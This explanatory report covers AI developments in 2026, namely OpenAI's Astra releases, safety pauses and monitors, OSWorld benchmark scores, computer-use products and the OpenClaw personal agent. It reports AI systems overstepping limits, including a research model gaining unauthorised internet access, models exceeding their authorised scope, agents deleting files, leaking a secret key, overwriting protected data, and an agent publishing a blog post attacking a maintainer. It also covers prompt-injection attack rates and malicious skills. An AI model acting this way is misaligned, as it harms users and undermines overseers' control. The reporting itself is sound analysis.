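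As one of the new safeguards, OpenAI now runs automated monitors on its more capable models when they use tools in training and testing. It estimates that the monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the models they monitor. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

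OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, and that only a small group of trusted testers would get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. An OpenAI vice-president warned that the safeguards might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

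Astra's improvement varied by task. Its "Critical" rating means that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. It also reports that Astra, with an updated harness, completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

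But the outside rankings that Willison quoted at the launch showed a smaller gain. Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index and two points more on its index for coding agents, at about the same cost. Customers may not have lost much from the delay in everyday programming. The restrictions mattered more in cybersecurity, where OpenAI thought the gain was large enough to be dangerous.

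### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. This pause was broader than the first. The Press Trust of India reported that it covered training, testing and other use of these models with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, which puts the start of the pause at about 20 September.

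OpenAI confirmed on 23 October that the pause had ended. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access and used teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, so another pause is quite possible.

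During the September pause, OpenAI also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Hale (2026) reported on 29 September in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said that OpenAI had planned a public release in October but that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had tested it for the same kind of problem. On difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when OpenAI tested it without the usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Either the problem returned in the model after Astra or other tests found something this one had missed. In both cases, Astra's perfect score was a poor guide to when OpenAI could release its successor.

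OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to Clubic's *OpenAI corrige une erreur et réduit votre quota Codex avec GPT-6.2*. Clubic also lists GPT-6.1 Sol among the models available to subscribers, so OpenAI had held back only one of the 6.1 models. The time between major releases grew from 56 days (GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra) to 75 days (GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2). Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest a delay of weeks rather than many months.

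### How far the public products lagged

The dates give only a minimum for how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of what customers had. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, 27 days before the first customers got it. GPT-6.1 Astra existed by 29 September, and customers first got a newer Astra model seven weeks later. The true gaps were longer, because OpenAI must have had both models before these dates. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the July break-in involved another unreleased model. OpenAI hasn't said whether it later released that model under another name, so the gap can't be calculated.

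If the time horizon doubles about every four months, as in METR's longer series, it grows by about 17% during a lag of 27 days and by about a third during a lag of seven weeks. Both increases are well within METR's margin of error, so a lag this short hardly matters to a forecast of the trend over two years. A six-month lag would matter, because the internal models' time horizon would be almost three times that of the public models.

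A delay matters more when a forecast depends on a particular event. A September prediction that GPT-6.1 Astra would be on sale in October would have been wrong, even though the model existed. No public product could have confirmed a correct July prediction that an AI system would reach OpenAI's Critical level by the end of August. Forecasters therefore need to say whether they are predicting that a model will exist, that selected customers will be able to use it, or that anyone will be able to buy it.

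It also helps to know whether a company has paused training or release. If it holds back a model but keeps training, its public products fall further behind its internal ones. If it pauses training, progress on its internal models slows too, and the effect may reach customers only months later. In either case, outsiders may see only that no new model has been released. OpenAI did both in September 2026, so the gap between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 is weak evidence of how fast its research was moving.

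Forecasts of adoption can err in the opposite direction if they rely on adoption inside the company. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff had adopted Codex by June, but most of its subscribers, who could already buy the same product, still weren't using it.

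## Computer use: scores on OSWorld and the products sold to the public

OpenAI began selling a computer-use agent, Operator, three months before it released Codex, but only Codex reached millions of people. Test scores alone would not have predicted this. On OSWorld, the main benchmark for computer use, the best score for a single model rose from 12% in 2024 to about 86% in August 2026. But the typical OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes. In a new version released in June 2026, most tasks take over an hour, and the best agent finished about one in five.

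### An OSWorld task and its check

For *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 369 tasks from tutorials, forums and their own experience. The tasks use ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the GIMP image editor. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset after every attempt. A script first sets up the machine's files and windows, often as they would be partway through someone's work. The agent then reads the instruction, looks at the screen, and clicks and types until it declares the task finished or impossible.

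A second script checks the result. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, the script checks whether any remain, regardless of how the agent removed them. The benchmark has 134 checking functions, because a spreadsheet, a browser setting and an edited photo all need different checks. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for example because the program no longer has the necessary feature, and the agent passes these only by reporting that it can't do them.

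The best model in the 2024 OSWorld paper, GPT-4, completed 12.24% of the tasks. It worked from a text listing of the buttons, menus and other elements on the screen, without seeing the screen itself. The best score from screenshots alone was 5.8%. Models struggled to click in exactly the right place, repeated actions that had already failed, and got stuck when an unexpected window appeared.

Computer science students completed 72.36% of the tasks, taking a median of 112 seconds each. They had never used the software or seen the tasks, so someone who uses LibreOffice every day would probably do better. The students did about equally well on every kind of task, but the models did far worse on tasks that involved several programs, where none scored above 8%.

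### From 12% to 86%

In July 2025 the benchmark's creators fixed tasks that users had reported as faulty and called the result OSWorld-Verified, according to the benchmark's home page, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*. They also let testers skip eight Google Drive tasks that often failed to start, so a score may cover 369 tasks or 361.

XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong also tests agents itself under uniform settings. To get one of these official results, a developer normally has to let the lab run the agent. Most of the scores in companies' announcements come from the companies' own tests.

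Developers' reported scores can differ considerably from outside measurements. In January 2025, OpenAI reported 38.1% for Operator's model on the original tasks. That July, the lab behind OSWorld measured 31.3% for OpenAI's computer-use model on the repaired tasks, according to a copy of the official results in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The repairs probably don't explain the gap. Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark scores, lists an outside result of 32.6% for the January model with a limit of 50 steps, and notes that OpenAI had used a different limit.

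The table combines official results with developers' own.

| Date | Model | Score | Tasks | Who ran the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | Original | Benchmark's creators |
| January 2025 | Operator's model | 38.1% | Original | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | Verified | XLANG Lab |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Verified | XLANG Lab |
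| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | Verified | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Verified | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | Verified | XLANG Lab |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified | XLANG Lab |

When agents passed the human score depends on which results one accepts. The AGI Company, a start-up, claimed 76.3% in October 2025, but the official results don't include its agent. In December, a system from Simular scored 72.6% in an official run, but it made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than the human score in February 2026, in Anthropic's own test. Single models first passed the human score in official results in April, when Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% and Holo3, a model trained specifically for computer use, scored 80.4%.

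The comparison with people is still imprecise. The students worked on the original tasks, some of which were faulty, so they might have scored higher on the repaired set. The agents also had more steps in which to recover from mistakes than GPT-4 had in 2024, when the limit was 15. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose with the limit, from 42.9% at 15 steps to 58.1% at 50 and 62.9% at 100.

By August 2026 the top scores were close together. Alibaba claimed 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max. Anthropic's own figure for Claude Fable 5, an average of five runs, was 85.0%, a point below the official figure. A system from the company Intelligence Indeed reached 90.2% in an official run, but it could write code as well as use the mouse and keyboard. Most official results come from a single run, and two runs of Holo3 had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one system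 is better than another.

### How a harness fix raised Claude Opus 4.7's score

Claude Opus 4.7 originally scored 78.0% on OSWorld-Verified, according to the model comparison site LLM Stats. In May 2026, Anthropic reported 83.4% for its successor, Opus 4.8, an apparent gain of 5.4 points in about six weeks.

Most of the gain came from changes to the test set-up. Anthropic fixed a bug in the zoom tool, which lets the model look more closely at part of the screen, and raised the limit on how much text the model could produce in each turn. It then retested Opus 4.7, which scored 82.8% according to Vellum, a company that makes tools for building with AI models, citing Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8. With the same set-up, Opus 4.8 therefore scored only 0.6 points higher than Opus 4.7, and the other 4.8 points of the gain came from the changes.

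Other Claude models also gained on the revised harness. Claude Mythos Preview rose from 79.6% to 85.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5%, compared with 72.1% in the official run. The higher scores reflect a real benefit for customers whose own software includes the better zoom tool. But a repair like this happens only once, so a forecaster who read the 5.4 points as six weeks of progress in the model would expect far too much from the next release.

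### OSWorld 2.0

The best agents scored above 80% on the original tasks, so the scores no longer separated them clearly. In June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 new tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original tasks. The researchers built 31 websites for the new tasks, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, to control what the agent would find there.

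In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It must learn the company's rules from a PDF guide, find the receipts in an email account, check the amounts against bank records and look up the employee's details in an earlier claim. A new email may arrive while the agent is working and change what it should claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve. A second language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts if the agent asks.

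A simple pass or fail would hide a lot on tasks this long, so each has an average of 27 checkpoints. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, gives the formulas for its two scores:

$$\text{partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad \text{full} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

*N* is the number of tasks, and *s*ᵢ is the share of the available credit that the agent earned on task *i*. The term in the second sum is 1 if the agent earned full credit and 0 otherwise. Epoch AI charts the full-completion score, while many developers advertise the partial-credit score.

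Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the paper, completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%, so it earned about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish. It must have done some tasks perfectly and gone badly wrong on others, because an agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8% would almost never finish a task.

The table gives some of the paper's results. The last column divides the average cost of an attempt by the share of tasks completed.

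| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per finished task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

Raising the step limit helped some models much more than others. With single actions, Claude Opus 4.7's partial score rose from 20.3% with a limit of 150 steps to 49.1% with 500, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% at 150 steps and gained only three points after that. Its full completion rate stayed at 13% throughout, so a lack of steps evidently didn't cause its remaining failures.

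The models fully completed a smaller share of the longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. On tasks that take a person 137 to 163 minutes, no model finished more than 10%, and on longer tasks, no model in the comparison finished any. There were only 108 tasks, so each group is small, but the decline is too large to dismiss.

### Where the agents went wrong

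The agents could usually operate the programs. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to agents losing track of the task. They forgot a stated requirement, missed information that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted their work without checking it.

One task involved a list of purchase orders. While the agent was reading one request, a chat message changed the rules, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents tended to continue with their original plan. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 worked through the program's interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but overlooked one approval.

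Those two mistakes were typical of the two models. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the screen. Bypassing the screen is efficient, but it can fail when the task depends on how the program itself handles a document. These descriptions come from a single run of each model.

Some failures came from the delay between taking a screenshot and acting on it. On a hotel booking site, an advertisement with a close button drifted across the page. The agent located the button in a screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. People can click a moving button without thinking, but even a model with better judgement would fail if it acted on an old screenshot.

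The agents rarely reviewed their work, and no model devoted more than about 7% of its effort to recovering from and repairing errors. In the computer-aided design program FreeCAD, agents read the measurements from an engineering drawing and built a support bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry.

Some agents did damage that a completion score wouldn't reveal. One uploaded a project to a code-hosting site along with a file containing a secret access key. Another found that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. In about a third of tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface a user would see. This is sometimes a sensible shortcut, but one agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

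### What GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% measures

OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. The students' score on the original benchmark was almost identical, but only by coincidence. They did two-minute tasks and had to pass every check, so the match doesn't show that Astra had caught up with people.

Astra's 72.6% is a partial score. Steel.dev notes that it comes from OpenAI's own test on the August release of the benchmark, which changed some tasks and their grading. OpenAI used only the 82 offline tasks of the 108 and reported the best result from any reasoning setting. The 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 is the rate of full completion on all 108 tasks in the June release.

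The different tasks probably account for only a few points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.6% in OpenAI's test at launch and 65.7% in its later test on the offline tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.6% in Anthropic's test and 70.2% on the offline tasks, according to OpenAI. The choice between partial and full scores matters far more. Systems with partial scores of 68% to 78% fully completed 28% to 44% of tasks, so Astra probably fully completed a share in or near that range. This would still be a clear improvement on June.

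Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's partners, ranks Claude Opus 5 first on its *OSWorld 2.0* results page, with 44.3% of tasks completed. The same page lists Opus 5 with the same reasoning setting at 31.4% and doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic claims 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but says it modified the tasks and grading. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 completed 32.0% of tasks in Meta's own test, while Snorkel AI's page lists it at 39.3%. The highest share of tasks fully completed therefore rose from about a fifth in June to between a third and just under a half by November, which makes the uncertainty about the current value more than half as large as the gain.

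### Time horizons for computer use and for software

METR applied its time-horizon method to other benchmarks in July 2025 and found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. The best software horizon at the time was about two hours, which implies one to three minutes for computer use. That estimate fits the OSWorld results from that summer, when the best systems completed about half of the tasks, whose median length was just under two minutes.

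OSWorld 2.0 allows a rough update of the time horizon for computer use, the task length at which models succeed half the time. The leading models of spring 2026 completed about 80% of the original OSWorld tasks, but less than a quarter of the new ones that take under 45 minutes. If the two sets of tasks were comparable, these models' horizon would be between two and 45 minutes. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours, which is 16 to 360 times as long. That range is too wide to show whether computer use has been catching up with software. The new tasks are also graded unusually strictly, which lowers the apparent horizon.

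Task length may also predict difficulty less well in computer use than in software. *OSWorld 2.0* compared human times with the average partial scores of five models. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 11% were easy for the agents (an average score above 70%) and 44% were hard (below 30%). Many of these short tasks involved moving objects or judging by eye whether an edited image or video looked right. Weaker models pulled the averages down, so the best agents would have found more of the tasks easy. Still, a single time horizon for computer use would hide the fact that an agent might complete a long form but fail to handle a moving pop-up.

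### The products

Anthropic released computer use in October 2024 as a test feature for developers, who had to supply the virtual computer and the program that carried out the clicks. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, needed no set-up because it ran in a browser on OpenAI's machines, but it required a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which cost $200 a month.

Operator lasted about seven months as a separate product. In July 2025 OpenAI combined it with its research tool to make ChatGPT agent, and included the new product in the $20 Plus subscription. OpenAI closed Operator's website at the end of August. The minimum price of access fell by 90% in half a year, but Plus subscribers could make only 40 requests a month, compared with 400 for Pro subscribers.

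Other products put the agent in the user's browser, where it can use sites the user is already logged in to. Perplexity, an AI search company, released its Comet browser in July 2025. Anthropic began testing a Chrome extension with 1,000 subscribers in August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser for Macs, in October.

Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released in January 2026, relies less on the screen. It applies Claude Code's method to office work. The user gives it access to a folder, and it reads, creates and reorganises the files there. Anthropic first offered it to Max subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month, and only on Macs.

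In spring 2026 coding agents gained control of the desktop. Codex could operate several Mac programs in the background while the user kept working in others. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #8*, thinks this makes a huge difference compared with an agent that takes over the screen while the user watches. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that computer use was even more useful than he had expected. Codex could also work in Chrome through a plug-in, which thezvi considered trying because he had found Claude's browser use impractical for repetitive tasks. He couldn't use the desktop feature because he didn't have a Mac and the Windows version wasn't ready.

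It is hard to say how many people use computer-use agents. OpenAI's 20 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work include people who never use that capability, and Anthropic's revenue figures for Claude Code don't separate it out. Computer use has probably spread more slowly than coding agents, though the evidence is indirect and nobody has published a direct comparison. In Anthropic's autonomy study from February 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the company's API, far more than any other field. OpenAI also ended Operator as a separate product within a year, whereas Claude Code's revenue run rate passed $1 billion in its first ten months.

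### Why computer use spread more slowly

*OSWorld-Human* (2025) argued that computer-use agents took so much longer than people that they were hard to use for anything interactive or urgent. That objection is now weaker for long jobs. In OpenAI's tests on OSWorld 2.0, which simulate normal delays, GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes per task and GPT-6 Astra about 40, both below the human median of 1.6 hours. Waiting is also less of a nuisance when the agent runs in the background. For a two-minute job, though, explaining the task to an agent may still take longer than doing it.

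In June 2026, cost was a strong reason not to use the best agents for long tasks. A person paid $50 an hour would do the median OSWorld 2.0 task for about $80, while the leading models cost $185 or more per finished task. Simular, which co-authored the benchmark and ran its own test, has since claimed 28.25% full completion at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per finished task. Even if its figures are right, the $56 excludes the time a person needs to check which of three or four attempts succeeded. Cost can't explain why people with flat-rate subscriptions don't use the feature more, except where the company limits the number of requests.

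Computer-use agents can make errors that can't be undone, such as sending a payment or an email to the wrong customer, whereas a programmer can restore an earlier version of the code. Anthropic's autonomy study classed only 0.8% of agents' actions through its API as irreversible, which could mean that the danger is small or that people avoid giving agents such work. Coding agents can also do lasting damage. thezvi quotes a user who asked Codex, running without restrictions, to clean up temporary files and saw it start deleting almost everything that lacked an online backup. The user kept using Codex but went back to running it with restrictions. Lasting errors seem to make people more careful without making them give up on agents.

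Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, is a bigger threat to an agent that uses the web than to one that mostly reads its owner's code. A browser agent reads pages and emails written by strangers, and may do so while logged in to the user's bank or inbox. When Anthropic tested its Chrome extension in August 2025, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without its new defences and 11.2% succeeded with them. At the lower rate, an agent that met ten independent attacks would have about a 70% chance of obeying at least one. However, ordinary users may meet such attacks very rarely, and defences have probably changed since.

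The risk of prompt injection clearly led companies to delay and restrict their releases. Anthropic limited the first test of its extension to 1,000 people and kept it off financial sites. There is less evidence that the risk reduced demand. OpenClaw, a free agent to which people gave access to their email and files, spread rapidly in early 2026 although it was vulnerable to the same attacks.

Many websites try to keep automated visitors out. XLANG Lab, which created OSWorld, offers instructions for routing an agent's traffic through another address, because sites that identify the agent as a bot can lower its score. For OSWorld 2.0, the researchers avoided the problem by building their own sites, so their results are weak evidence of how often real sites would block an agent. Some site owners have gone to court. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity to stop Comet from shopping on Amazon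 for its users. Blocking matters most for shopping and travel, which the makers of browser agents liked to demonstrate, and has much less effect on work inside a company's own systems.

**Weak checks on results** are the explanation that best fits the evidence. A coding agent can run the project's tests, and so can the person who receives its work, but most office tasks have nothing similar. In the original OSWorld, writing and examining the automatic check took about two hours per task, for tasks that take a person about two minutes. That effort makes sense for a benchmark that people will run thousands of times, but a user who wants one expense claim has to inspect the result by eye. If a careful inspection takes nearly as long as the job, there is little point in delegating it.

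Weak checks also make the other problems worse. A 30% completion rate would be tolerable if the agent could identify the tasks it hadn't finished and hand them back. The bracket with the wrong geometry would cause no harm if it failed a test before anyone used it.

The comparison between coding and computer use may also become less meaningful, because agents increasingly do office work with little use of the screen. Cowork edits files directly, and OpenAI added more than 90 plug-ins that connect Codex to other services. An agent that files a report through a plug-in avoids moving pop-ups and misplaced clicks, though someone still has to check the report. If this continues, screen control could remain a fallback for programs that agents can't operate any other way, and low use of it wouldn't show that agents had failed to spread in offices.

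## OpenClaw: a free personal agent and the products that followed it

In November 2025 the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published Warelay, a weekend project that relayed WhatsApp messages. By 30 January 2026 it had become OpenClaw, a personal agent with more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. In between it was called Clawdis, Clawdbot and Moltbot. Steinberger dropped "Clawdbot" on 27 January after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and dropped "Moltbot" three days later because he had never liked the sound of it. By the end of October 2026, Google, SpaceXAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced their own always-on agents.

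### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is a harness that runs continuously on a laptop, a home server, a rented machine or another computer the user chooses. The user writes to it in a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. OpenClaw passes the message to a language model, which requests tools in a loop, as coding agents do. OpenClaw then sends the answer back as a chat message. Most users pay a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek for access to a model, but OpenClaw can also use one that runs on the user's own hardware.

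Foroudian's *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform* lists two features that set OpenClaw apart from a chatbot: a lasting memory and scheduled tasks that start without a new message. Suppose a user asks for a list of unpaid invoices every Friday and adds that small ones don't matter. The agent can save both instructions. On Friday the schedule starts the loop, the model searches the user's email, and the list arrives in the chat without the small invoices.

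Users extend the agent with skills. Each skill is a folder containing a file of instructions for one kind of task, including how to call the tools it needs. Some skills come with OpenClaw, and users can write their own or install other people's. A skill in the user's workspace takes precedence over one that came with OpenClaw, so users can change how the agent does a job by editing a text file.

### Why it didn't need a new model

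OpenClaw worked with models that people could already rent or download, and it wasn't the first agent of its kind. Claude Code, ChatGPT agent and Manus were already on sale, according to Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a user's look back after a year. The article attributes OpenClaw's success to its free, open-source software and familiar chat window. *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026) also describes a tool that felt newer than it was.

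Steinberger combined existing parts in a form people wanted. A forecaster who followed only model releases would have had no reason to expect a popular personal agent in January 2026, because no model released that month made it possible.

The models may still have mattered. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in the same month that Steinberger published his first code, and many developers say coding agents became reliable around then. A year earlier, the same harness might have failed too often to attract anyone. OpenClaw is good evidence that a new harness can make existing models much more useful, but it doesn't show how long models had been good enough for such a harness to work.

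### What the popularity figures measure

In OpenClaw's announcement of its final name, Steinberger reported over 100,000 GitHub stars and 2 million visitors in a week. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, reported over 114,000 stars on the same day. By 2 March, 31 days later, the number of stars had more than doubled to 247,000, and there were 47,700 forks, which are copies of the code that other people can modify.

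A GitHub star is a bookmark that anyone with an account can add in one click without installing the program, and few people remove it when they lose interest. The total can therefore keep rising while use falls. Visits are also an imperfect measure of use because they include people who only read the page.

Xataka reported that about 42,000 OpenClaw installations were exposed to the internet at one point. If that count is right, at least that many copies were running, not counting those that outsiders couldn't reach. This is better evidence of use than the 247,000 stars, though some of the exposed copies may have been forgotten experiments.

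None of these figures measures how many people kept using OpenClaw. The Xataka writer says he has set up and abandoned several of these agents, but he has had one on his own hardware ever since he first tried OpenClaw, and he now likes a rival called Hermes. A retention figure for OpenClaw alone could count someone like him as a lost user even though he still uses personal agents.

Interest was especially strong in China. In March people queued in Shenzhen to have OpenClaw installed, and Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. Developers in China also adapted it to DeepSeek's models and to Chinese messaging apps. OpenClaw still had an audience in the autumn, when *Zero to Agent in 30 Minutes* (Smith, 2026) introduced O'Reilly's readers to building an assistant with it.

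### Moltbook and agents that acted unasked

Some of the attention came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January. Agents could post and reply to each other while people watched. Posts on Moltbook are weak evidence of what agents do on their own, because people could join too. A Wired reporter did so within days, and 404 Media reported on 1 February that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Meta later bought Moltbook.

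Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged "openclaw"*, reports that Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request that was clearly AI-generated. The account behind it replied with a link to a blog post it had published accusing him of prejudice. Willison thinks an OpenClaw agent was running the account autonomously, though outsiders can't easily rule out that its owner had encouraged the post.

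In another case, a computer science student, Jack Luo, told his agent to explore its abilities and join platforms for agents. He later found that it had created a profile for him on an experimental dating site and was screening possible matches. He hadn't asked for this, but his broad instruction had left the agent to decide what counted as exploring. He said the profile didn't represent him properly.

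### The security record

A personal agent's access to many accounts makes it both useful and dangerous. TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, an opinion piece by an employee of the firm Arcova, explains that organisations usually protect email, files and payments separately. An agent that can use all of them removes this separation. A single email containing a prompt injection might get the agent to read private files and send them out without the user clicking anything.

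In January, Willison thought OpenClaw was the software most likely to cause a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. OpenClaw was easy to attack. Besides the exposed installations, Xataka mentions a flaw that let an attacker take over a personal installation if its owner clicked once. The security firm Koi Security audited 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public store and found that 341, or about one in eight, were malicious. In late January, researchers at Cisco tested a third-party skill that sent out data without the user's knowledge.

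These findings show how exposed users were, but not how many were harmed. Malicious skills may have made up much less than one in eight of the skills people installed, since an attacker can upload many skills that nobody downloads.

In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, partly because it worried that data would be leaked or deleted without authorisation. Meanwhile, several local governments were offering support to companies that built on OpenClaw. Microsoft's response was also mixed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing its own OpenClaw-based product, ClawPilot.

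### Repairs up to version 2.0

The 30 January release included 34 security-related changes, and Steinberger began recruiting more maintainers because he could no longer manage the project alone. He also warned users that nobody in the industry had solved prompt injection. OpenClaw later worked with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check the skills in its store. Scanning helps against known malicious code, but TechRadar notes that a harmful skill may consist of ordinary written instructions, which conventional security tools have trouble recognising.

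Version 2.0 came out on 30 August. It was faster to install, had a new interface and let several people share a session in the cloud. According to The Register's review, its security was still poor by default. The program didn't encrypt the passwords and access keys it stored on disk. It had a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, but users had to turn it on. Shared sessions also didn't separate users' files or network access.

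This combination is worrying because the difficult installation had kept out some of the people least able to protect themselves. Earlier in the year, one maintainer had warned that anyone who couldn't use a command line shouldn't use OpenClaw. Version 2.0 made it easier for such people to install the program, but they still had to know which protections to switch on. VentureBeat suggested that companies might prefer NanoClaw, an alternative that isolates its agents by design.

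### How long the large companies took

OpenAI was the first to respond. It hired Steinberger, who announced on 14 February that he was joining the company and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw. The figures in the table are days since 30 January, when OpenClaw was already spreading fast under its final name. Counting from Warelay's first release would add 67 days to each.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after 30 January | First customers |
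| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steinberger joins OpenAI | 14 February | 15 | – |
| Google announces Gemini Spark | 19 May | 109 | Beta for US subscribers to AI Ultra |
| SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot | 11 August | 193 | Beta for Grok and Cursor subscribers |
| Meta launches Muse | 8 September | 221 | Anyone in the US, with a free version |
| OpenAI launches dots | 29 September | 242 | Pro and Business Premium subscribers |
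| Anthropic announces Claude Duet | October | 244 to 274 | Early testers |

The lags between OpenClaw and the products that followed don't measure how long it takes to copy it, because at least two of them grew out of their companies' earlier work. jetstream.blog's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) describes Google's product as a development of Gemini Agent, which AI Ultra subscribers already had. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), Grok Bot began as a prototype for the company's own staff.

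Muse is the clearest case of imitation. Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) reports that Meta modelled it on OpenClaw. A Meta vice-president said the company had delayed the release in April to make the agent more secure. Meta therefore seems to have had a nearly finished product within about three months of OpenClaw's rise, and then spent roughly five more making it safe enough to sell. Steinberger, by contrast, had released OpenClaw first and fixed its problems while it was publicly available.

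The dates also don't show how much access differed. Google first offered Spark to trusted testers and in a beta (Google, *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments*, 2026). On 24 July it opened Spark to US subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan and to AI Ultra subscribers in most other countries. *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026) lists the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria as exceptions. Google has since renamed the agent Tasks in Gemini and made it free in six countries, according to UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*.

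Muse reached more people at once because it was free and available through WhatsApp as well as its own app. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* cites an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower of about 2.8 million downloads in two weeks. Downloads overstate regular use, but unlike a GitHub star, each one put the agent on someone's phone.

### What the companies changed

OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, but the companies gave each agent a virtual machine in the cloud. The agent can work while the user's devices are off, and a mistake is less likely to damage the user's files. The companies also decide which actions need the user's approval and which are forbidden. Google's agent asks before it buys something. Dots can use saved passwords without showing them to the model. When they have no assigned task, they can look for useful information but can't send messages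 or change anything. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent* reports that Duet may not trade stocks or move money between accounts, even if the user agrees.

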